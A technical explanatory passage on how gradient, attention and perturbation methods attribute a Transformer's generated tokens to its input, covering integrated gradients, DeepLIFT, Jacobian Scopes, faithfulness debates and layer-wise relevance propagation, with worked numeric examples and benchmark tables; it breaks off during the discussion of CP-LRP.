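# How gradient, attention and perturbation methods attribute a Transformer's generated text to its input

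## What does it mean to attribute generated text to its input?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the number is the token's attribution score. Shading each token by its score turns the text into a heatmap. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes one score per input token as the most common form of what she calls a highlight explanation.

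Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives two examples of practical uses for attribution. A developer who finds an invented fact in a machine-written summary needs to know whether it came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. A safety researcher wants to know which part of a request triggered a harmful answer. Researchers developed most attribution techniques on classifiers, which process a text once and return a single label. A text generator instead predicts one token at a time and adds each token to the input for the next prediction.

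### How a Transformer writes a token

In an example from Nguyen, a model prompted to translate "The dog is black." into French generates "Le chien est noir." Suppose that each word is one token and that the model has generated "Le chien est" so far. These three tokens are the prefix, the text the model has already generated and now takes as input to predict the next token.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model first looks up an embedding for every token, a vector of numbers (512 of them in the original design), and takes in information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer several attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector *q* for the position it is updating, and a key vector *k*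 and a value vector *v* for every position it may draw on. It compares the query with each key and uses the results to weight the values:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The share $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of position *j* for position *i*. If the value vector at position *j* is small, *j* passes very little on to *i* even when $a_{ij}$ is large.

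The layer adds the heads' output to the vector already at the position through a residual connection, so the old content is kept. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running total at each position as a residual stream that every component reads from and writes to. After a few layers, the vector above "black" may hold information about the dog, and the vector above "est" information about the colour. This is called context mixing, and it is why a score for a position deep inside the network does not directly give a score for the input token below it.

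After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "noir" had a logit of 9, "sombre" had a logit of 7 and all other tokens had far lower logits, "noir" would get a probability of about 0.88 and "sombre" about 0.12. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again.

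### What the model reads

Decoder-only models, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen, process the prompt and the prefix as one sequence. A mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so the position of "est" can attend to the whole prompt and to "Le chien", but not to anything after "est". The model applies the same computation to words the user typed and words it generated.

The original Transformer was an encoder-decoder model, as are many translation systems and Google's T5 models. The encoder reads the source, in this case the English sentence, all at once, and every source token can attend to every other. The decoder reads the prefix with the mask applied. Cross-attention connects the two, using queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output. Source and prefix therefore reach the prediction by separate routes, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed.

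Other Transformers are encoder-only, and BERT is the best-known example. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as suited to comprehension tasks, whereas decoder-only models generate free-form text. According to Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, most existing attribution methods were built for encoder-based models and fit token-by-token generation poorly. They make this claim while proposing a replacement, but even without it, a result on a BERT classifier is no evidence about a model that takes its own output as input.

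### One score per token, one row per step

An attribution method is a function. Its inputs are the model, the tokens the model read and the number to be explained; its output is one score for each token:

$$A:\ \big(\text{model},\ (x_1,\dots,x_n),\ f\big)\ \mapsto\ (s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give nearly this definition, but with the generated token in place of *f*. The token alone doesn't specify what is being explained, because the model assigns it several numbers. The explained quantity *f* is the number the method divides among the inputs, such as the logit of "noir", its log-probability, or the difference between the logits of "noir" and "sombre".

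Attributing a token's logit can give a different result from attributing its probability. Suppose "noir" and "sombre" are the only two candidates, and removing the word "dog" from the input would lower both logits by 2. The word then affects the logit of "noir" but not its probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, which stays the same.

Nguyen tested how much the choice of explained quantity affects attributions. He applied Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, to a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 factual questions, and changed only that quantity. The rank correlation between the resulting orderings of prompt tokens would be 1 if the choice made no difference, but it was 0.57 between logit and log-probability and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Some of the reordering may be numerical error, because the method's scores on this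 model often fail to add up to the change they should account for. Even so, two heatmaps of the same word are hard to compare if their makers do not state which quantity they explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this choice among the field's open problems, along with whether to score word fragments, sentences or whole retrieved documents.

One prediction gives one row of scores. A generated text gives a table. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Inseq*, a 2023 paper on a software library for attributing generated text, print one for an English-to-Dutch translation by M2M-100, an encoder-decoder model from before the current generation. The source is "The teacher loses her job"; the scores come from a gradient method. With one row for each generated token, the table looks like this:

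| Generated token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

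The five columns on the left hold the source. The triangle on the right holds the prefix, which starts empty and grows by one token at each step. The table for a decoder-only model has the same shape, with the prompt in the left-hand columns.

In the row for "zijn", the model has translated "her" as "his". The source word "her" has the highest score, but the three Dutch words already generated have a combined score of 0.37, against 0.44 for the whole English sentence. One of the three is "leraar", a male teacher, which the model had generated two steps earlier. Sarti and colleagues suspected that a bias towards masculine forms caused both word choices. When they substituted the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and the correct pronoun "haar", the noun's score for the pronoun rose by 0.18. A single sentence can suggest this hypothesis but is not enough to confirm it.

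### Why generation is harder than classification

Each row of the table is an ordinary classification problem, so, as Walker and Ewetz point out, any attribution method for classifiers can explain a single step. But the classes are the whole vocabulary, about 37,000 tokens in the English-German system of 2017, whereas a sentiment classifier may have two. A score that explains why "noir" became likely does not show which of the thousands of other tokens it beat. If the software draws tokens at random, the output may also contain words to which the model gave a low probability, and no score on an input token accounts for the random choice.

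The prefix complicates attribution more than the vocabulary does. In Nguyen's illustration of the French sentence, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to the prefix "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective much more likely. A reader looking for the source of the colour could conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. When the prefix stays in the model's input but is not scored, the attribution moves to "black". Both maps can be correct, because the first scores the English sentence and the prefix together, while the second scores only the English sentence.

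In his measurements on the 120 questions, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question 25%. Another 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the sequence, and the rest went to the system prompt. Barring the generated prefix from receiving scores also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. These figures come from one method and mainly one small model, with answers of at most 16 tokens. The prefix's share could be quite different in a long answer, because the prefix grows while the prompt does not.

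Making a single heatmap for a whole answer requires reducing the table to one score per token. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages each prompt token's scores over all steps and discards the scores on generated tokens. This is simple, but it loses any influence the prompt had through the text the model had already generated. Walker and Ewetz consider this loss serious when a model reasons in steps, because the final answer may depend much more on an intermediate result than on the question.

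### Three families of methods, and the baseline

Three broad families of methods can fill in such a table. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the explained quantity is to a small change in a token's embedding. Attention methods trace how information flowed between positions to the output. Perturbation methods remove or replace a token and measure how the explained quantity changes.

These are different measurements, and they can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a prompt mentions the dog's colour twice, information may flow from both mentions, yet deleting either one alone may not change the output. A measurement may also not show what its user assumes it does. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) repeats an older warning that attention weights do not necessarily reflect a token's actual contribution to the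 output.

"Without the token" also needs a definition, because a Transformer has no natural setting for an absent word. The analyst has to choose a baseline, the neutral input or replacement against which the method measures a token's contribution. They can delete "black", replace it with a mask or another word, or set its embedding to zero. Each choice compares the real prompt with a different alternative. The logit of "noir" should fall sharply if "white" replaces "black". If the analyst deletes "black" instead, the model may still predict a colour, and "black" will seem to have mattered less.

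Some gradient methods depend on a baseline too. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and shares out the difference between the two outputs, so that in theory

$$\sum_i s_i = f(\text{input}) - f(\text{baseline})$$

Nguyen used a baseline of all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any word. He excluded the prefix from the scoring by setting each prefix token's baseline to its real embedding, which leaves no difference to attribute and makes the token's score exactly zero. Raw attention weights and plain gradients need no baseline, but an analyst can't tell from them what the output would have been without a given token.

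### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can look convincing but misrepresent how the model produced its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what the output depended on.

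Someone could make a plausible heatmap of the French example without using the model at all, by shading "dog" for "chien" and "black" for "noir" with the help of a bilingual dictionary. Any reader who knows some French would find it convincing. But the map would look the same if the model had generated "noir" from the preceding words "Le chien est" alone, and would have done so even if the input had said "white". The map would then be unfaithful, and readers couldn't tell by inspecting it.

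Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and perform better at their task. The system is useful even though its highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a third property separate from the other two.

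Asking people to rate heatmaps therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the model reached its answer. If they did, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the important words don't solve this problem, since they record what a model ought to have used. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the possible harm with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

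Using one score per token also limits how faithful an attribution can be. The output "noir" depends on "black" and "French" together, and two separate scores cannot show that each word's effect depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps rest on the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Sun raises the same difficulty with a fact-checking example, in which a name matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence.

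Jacovi and Goldberg expected that critics could always find inputs on which a given method fails, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might then be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs to a model but not others.

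## How do gradient methods score input tokens?

Take the French example again, in a decoder-only model, with the logit of "noir" as the explained quantity *f*. The embedding of "black" is a vector $x_i$ with *d* entries. A gradient method computes how fast *f* would rise or fall if one of those entries changed slightly. It does so by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input. In training, developers use backpropagation to get derivatives with respect to the weights. For attribution the weights stay fixed, and one backward pass gives a gradient vector for every input token:

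$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

If the embedding moves by a small vector δ, *f* changes by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. A heatmap needs one number per token, but $g_i$ has *d* components.

### Norm or dot product

Ferrando and colleagues give two common ways to collapse the vector:

$$\text{gradient norm:}\ \ s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input:}\ \ s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

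The norm $\lVert g_i \rVert$ measures how sensitive *f* is to the embedding. Moving the embedding a small distance ε in any direction changes *f* by at most about $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$. The direction that causes the largest change may not lead towards any real word. The norm is also never negative, so it can't show whether "black" made "noir" more or less likely.

The dot product estimates a token's contribution to *f* by using the gradient at the input to approximate linearly how much *f* would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. Suppose the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The gradient's norm is about 3.04. The products are 1 and −3, which sum to −2, an estimate that the token lowers the logit by 2. Products with opposite signs can also cancel. With the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −2), the dot product is zero, although the logit is quite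 sensitive to the token.

Some implementations of gradient times input take the norm of the products instead of their sum. In the first example, the norm is 3.16, which loses the minus sign. Two heatmaps with the same method name may therefore show different quantities.

### Saturation

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a one-variable network:

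$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The output is 0 at the baseline, *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1, and stays at 1 for larger *x*. This flattening is called saturation. At the input *x* = 2, the curve is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though *x* is the only variable and increasing it from the baseline raised the output from 0 to 1.

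Probabilities saturate too. The derivative of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.11 if "noir" has a probability of 0.88 and 0.001 if it has 0.999. As the model becomes more certain, the gradient of the probability shrinks for every input token. Attributing the logit instead of the probability avoids this, but units inside the network can still saturate.

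SmoothGrad averages an attribution over *N* copies of the input with random noise added:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} A_i(x + \eta_n), \qquad \eta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $A_i$ is the score from some other method, usually the plain gradient. Averaging makes the map less noisy, but it helps against saturation only if the added noise moves some copies of the input to where the function has a slope. With σ = 0.1, almost no copies of *x* = 2 fall below 1, so the average gradient stays at 0. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.16.

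### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect the gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input. For entry *j* of token *i*, integrated gradients is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij}$$

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying the integral by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

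In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a number of points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, only two lie on the slope, and the score comes out as 0.8, which is 0.2 too low. Any gap between the total of the scores and the change in the output shows that the approximation is too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to bring the total within 5% of that change, but 100 to 1,000 for a pre-Transformer translation system.

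DeepLIFT avoids the integral. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and replaces the derivative of each unit with the slope between the two results. For a unit that turns *z* into *y*, with values *z′* and *y′* at the baseline,

$$m = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,(x_{ij} - x'_{ij})$$

where $m_{ij}$ combines the slopes of all units between the entry and the output, much as backpropagation combines derivatives. In the example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The slope is ½, the two minus signs in the formula cancel, and ½ × 2 again gives 1. Relevance propagation, which has a section of its own, rests on a similar layer-by-layer calculation.

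### Two axioms, and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify integrated gradients because they had found no experiment that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. The two axioms most relevant here are completeness and implementation invariance. Completeness requires the scores to sum to *f*(input) − *f*(baseline). Implementation invariance requires the scores to be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input, even if their internals differ.

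DeepLIFT satisfies the first but not the second. Their counterexample uses two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks compute the same function. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. At the baseline, the outer ReLU's input is −1 in the first network and 0 in the second, so DeepLIFT uses a different slope for each.

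Completeness and implementation invariance are weak guarantees for anyone who wants to know what a model relied on. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among tokens, so a method that credited the entire difference to the first token of every prompt would satisfy it. The bilingual-dictionary heatmap satisfies implementation invariance because it doesn't use the model at all. Methods that integrate gradients along other paths from baseline to input also meet both axioms. Among these path methods, only integrated gradients, which uses the straight line, always gives equal scores to variables with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods in advance and don't make the method free of assumptions.

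Attribution methods can divide credit differently even for a simple function. Let *f* be the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first number. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each input's effect over the possible orders of switching the inputs from baseline to actual values, and gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

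Implementation invariance is also hard to reconcile with faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that the axiom requires attributions to ignore every aspect of a model's implementation. Two models that reach the same outputs by different internal processes must therefore get the same heatmap. The heatmap can describe how outputs depend on inputs, but not the process that produced them.

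### Does the map change when the model does?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. They first replaced the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also trained a model on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it doesn't depend much on what the model has learned and so can't help anyone debug it.

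All the models tested were image classifiers. Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps looked much the same for a random network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results: the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline came from the input.

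This weakness does not carry over directly to text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on a BERT sentiment classifier, an encoder-only model. After randomization, the median similarity between the old and new integrated-gradients maps was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. A token's score is a sum over its many embedding entries, and the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. The entries also have no visible pattern like the edges in a photograph. Terms cannot cancel in a norm, so the result provides little evidence about maps that use one.

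It also leaves the question open for text generators. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask lets early tokens reach the output through more positions than late ones, even if every weight is random. Some of an attribution map's structure could therefore survive randomization because it comes from the mask rather than from learning.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomization test's results depend on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats a warning from 2023 that maps can remain misleadingly similar after randomization because patterns from the input survive it. Passing the test is not strong evidence for a method, since random noise generated from the model's weights would also pass.

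### No zero, and no words on the way

Text has no counterpart to the black image, a valid input that a person would accept as showing nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Others use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that training never adjusts this embedding, so it may lie close to some real words and far from others.

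The straight path between the baseline and "black" is also a problem, because it passes through points that are not the embedding of any word and that never occurred in training. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends the path so that it stays near real words. Starting from the input word, the algorithm picks an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It adjusts any entry of the anchor that lies outside the range between word and baseline, so that no entry reverses direction along the path, and repeats the search from the adjusted point. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead spaces points evenly along the straight line first and then looks for the nearest words.

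Sanyal and Ren tested their method on three encoder-only sentiment classifiers, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using three sets of film reviews. It did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. For BERT on one dataset, removing the fifth of the words that their method scored highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.29, compared with 0.24 for ordinary integrated gradients.

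That gain disappeared when Enguehard used the embedding of the mask token, which BERT-type models learn as a stand-in for hidden words, as the baseline. The ordinary straight path then beat the discretized one in 26 of 27 comparisons across the same models, datasets and three metrics. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than how far the path's points were from real words.

Enguehard's own repair addresses a different fault. Integrated gradients moves all words towards the baseline together, so halfway along, the model reads a sentence made entirely of half-words. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Before a final rescaling, the entries for word *i* add up to

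$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

The right-hand side is leave-one-out with a mask. Summing over the embedding entries removes the dependence on the path, so with an exact integral, the repaired gradient method ranks words the same way as a perturbation method that masks them one by one.

On BERT, with the same dataset as the 0.29 result, the probability drop was 0.39 for the sequential version and 0.35 for ordinary integrated gradients, both using the mask baseline. The sequential version did worse in some other comparisons, such as RoBERTa on long IMDB reviews. The metrics also give it some advantage, because they mask words and the method scores words by the effect of masking them. Enguehard suggested extending the method to generators like GPT-2 but did not test this. GPT-2 has no mask token, so the method would have to use padding instead.

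More direct evidence about the zero baseline in decoder-only models comes from *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which plots the gradients at successive points of the path for LLaMA-3.2. Near the baseline, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the first few tokens, whatever these were. Liu and colleagues explain this by attention sinks, the tendency of many language models to direct much of their attention to the start of the sequence. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. In the resulting map, "Columbia" did not stand out, although it was the word that had raised the logit of "liberal" in their example. The same effect may explain part of the attribution that Nguyen found for the start-of-sequence marker, since he also used a zero baseline.

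### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues dropped the path, returned to the plain gradient and changed the explained quantity instead. Let *y* be the model's final vector at the last position, after normalization, and *W* the matrix that turns it into logits, *z* = *Wy*. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ is the table of derivatives of every entry of *y* with respect to every entry of token *t*'s embedding. Computing all of it would take one backward pass per entry of *y*. One pass is enough if the analyst first chooses a direction *v*:

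$$s_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

The score is the farthest that a small change to token *t* can move *y* along *v*, divided by the size of the change. Liu and colleagues propose three directions for *v*.

**Semantic Scope** explains the target token's logit, $v^{\top} y$, where *v* is that token's row of *W*. Its score is the same as the gradient norm.

**Fisher Scope** explains the whole output distribution. The natural measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, but its gradient is zero at the unchanged input, because that is where the divergence is smallest. The first informative term is quadratic. It depends on the Fisher information matrix, which the model's probabilities *p* determine directly:

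$$F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} J_t^{\top} F J_t\, \delta$$

Fisher Scope takes as *v* the leading eigenvector of *F*, the direction in which a small movement of *y* changes the distribution most. If only "noir" and "sombre" had non-negligible probability, this would be the direction from one token's row of *W* to the other's, and the score would be proportional to the gradient norm of the difference between their logits. This is close to contrastive attribution, but the user doesn't have to specify the alternative token. With many candidates, a single direction captures less of the total sensitivity. In LLaMA-3.2 1B it accounted for about 37% on average, although using up to 256 directions improved the ablation results only slightly.

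**Temperature Scope** explains how certain the model is by setting *v* in the direction of *y*. If *y* grows longer without changing direction, all logits grow by the same factor and the probabilities sharpen. For example, doubling logits of 9 and 7 for "noir" and "sombre" would raise the probability of "noir" from 0.88 to 0.98. The score treats the relative pattern of the logits as fixed, so it misses a token that makes the model more certain by changing which candidates are likely. Liu and colleagues recommend it for number sequences, where the predicted probabilities form a bell curve over neighbouring values. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

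For the ablation test they used six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks. In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and in the other task it predicts the last word of an English translation from German. On 1,000 passages per task they replaced the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the correct token's log-probability. The averages are as follows, with a larger fall counting as better:

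| Model and task | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
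| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
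| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

In each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the better of the two older methods. The Scope performed significantly better in ten rows. There was no clear difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation, and integrated gradients performed clearly better for Gemma-3 4B on translation. Fisher and Temperature Scope do well even though neither uses the correct token and the test measures only that token's probability. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that change the whole distribution are mostly the ones its likely predictions depend on.

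The Scopes' ten wins are by only 0.03 to 0.16, whereas the best method in every row beats random removal by at least 0.6. The Scopes also had more chances to win, with three methods entered against two. Semantic Scope, the plain gradient norm, beats gradient times input in only six of the twelve rows, so the Scopes' advantage comes mainly from explaining something other than one logit. Integrated gradients falls far behind on LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B but ties with gradient times input on both Qwen models, so the claim that path integration does badly in language models fits some models better than others.

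The rankings also depend on the replacement embedding. When Liu and colleagues used padding embeddings instead of zero vectors, a Scope ranked first or tied for first in all twelve rows, including the one where integrated gradients had ranked first. On Gemma-3 1B, however, the five gradient methods scored within 0.02 of one another with this replacement. Liu and colleagues tested both older methods in their unsigned form, with a norm over the embedding entries, so the results do not show how the signed dot product, or integrated gradients with scores that add up, would have performed on these models.

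## How does relevance propagation differ from a plain gradient?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the quantity being explained, whereas the scores from gradient times input need not add up to that quantity. LRP starts with a number at the output, such as the logit of "noir", and passes it backward layer by layer. At each layer, it uses fixed rules to split a unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it. Researchers first used LRP to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the Transformer to score attention heads.

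The rules aim for conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer has the same total:

$$\sum_t R_t^{(l)} = f \qquad \text{for every layer } l$$

Here $R_t^{(l)}$ is the relevance of position *t* in layer *l*, and layer 0 holds the input embeddings. If the logit of "noir" is 9, the scores of all prompt and prefix tokens should add up to 9. In integrated gradients, the scores should add up to the difference between the logit for the actual input and the logit for a baseline input. The analyst doesn't choose a baseline in LRP, but its rules have one built in because they measure most contributions against an input of zero.

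### The epsilon rule

A unit *j* in a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose a unit has the inputs 2 and 1, the weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so *z* = 4. If the unit has a relevance of 8, then, ignoring ε, the inputs receive 6/4 × 8 = 12 and −2/4 × 8 = −4, which add up to 8. With a bias of 1, *z* would be 5 and the inputs would receive 9.6 and −3.2. The remaining 1.6 stays with the bias, so in a real model the sum of the token scores can differ from the logit by the amount assigned to the biases.

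Backpropagation gives the same result. A relevance of 8 at *z* = 4 corresponds to a gradient of 8/4 = 2. Multiplying that gradient by the weights gives 6 and −4 at the inputs, and multiplying these by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 12 and −4. LRP and gradient times input are therefore the same calculation in a linear layer, and differ only where the network is not linear.

### Activations and normalization

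Llama's feed-forward layers use the SiLU activation function, $g(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. At *z* = 1, its output is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so gradient times input credits the unit's input with more than the unit's output. Near *z* = −1.28, the slope is zero and the input gets no credit, although the output is −0.28. LRP passes the unit's relevance to its input unchanged, which is equivalent to replacing the slope *g*′(*z*) with the ratio *g*(*z*)/*z*. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero would use the same ratio.

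Normalization layers cause a larger discrepancy. They divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, so the first entry of the output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Gradient times input gives the two input entries scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which add up to zero instead of 0.85. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary linear approximation leaves over 99% of the relevance in the bias at typical settings. LRP treats the divisor as a constant, which gives scores of 0.85 and 0. These add up to the output, but they don't reflect that a larger second entry would have shrunk it.

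### Where attention multiplies

An attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, so their product is 2, and the relevance of this product is also 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, which doubles the total relevance to 4. The two main versions of LRP for Transformers avoid this doubling in different ways.

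CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, holds the attention weights fixed. The value gets the whole relevance of 2, so none reaches the queries and keys through the weight. In the French example, a head may carry information about the colour from "black" because "dog" made it attend there. CP-LRP assigns relevance to "black" for that information but none to "dog" for its effect on where the head attends.

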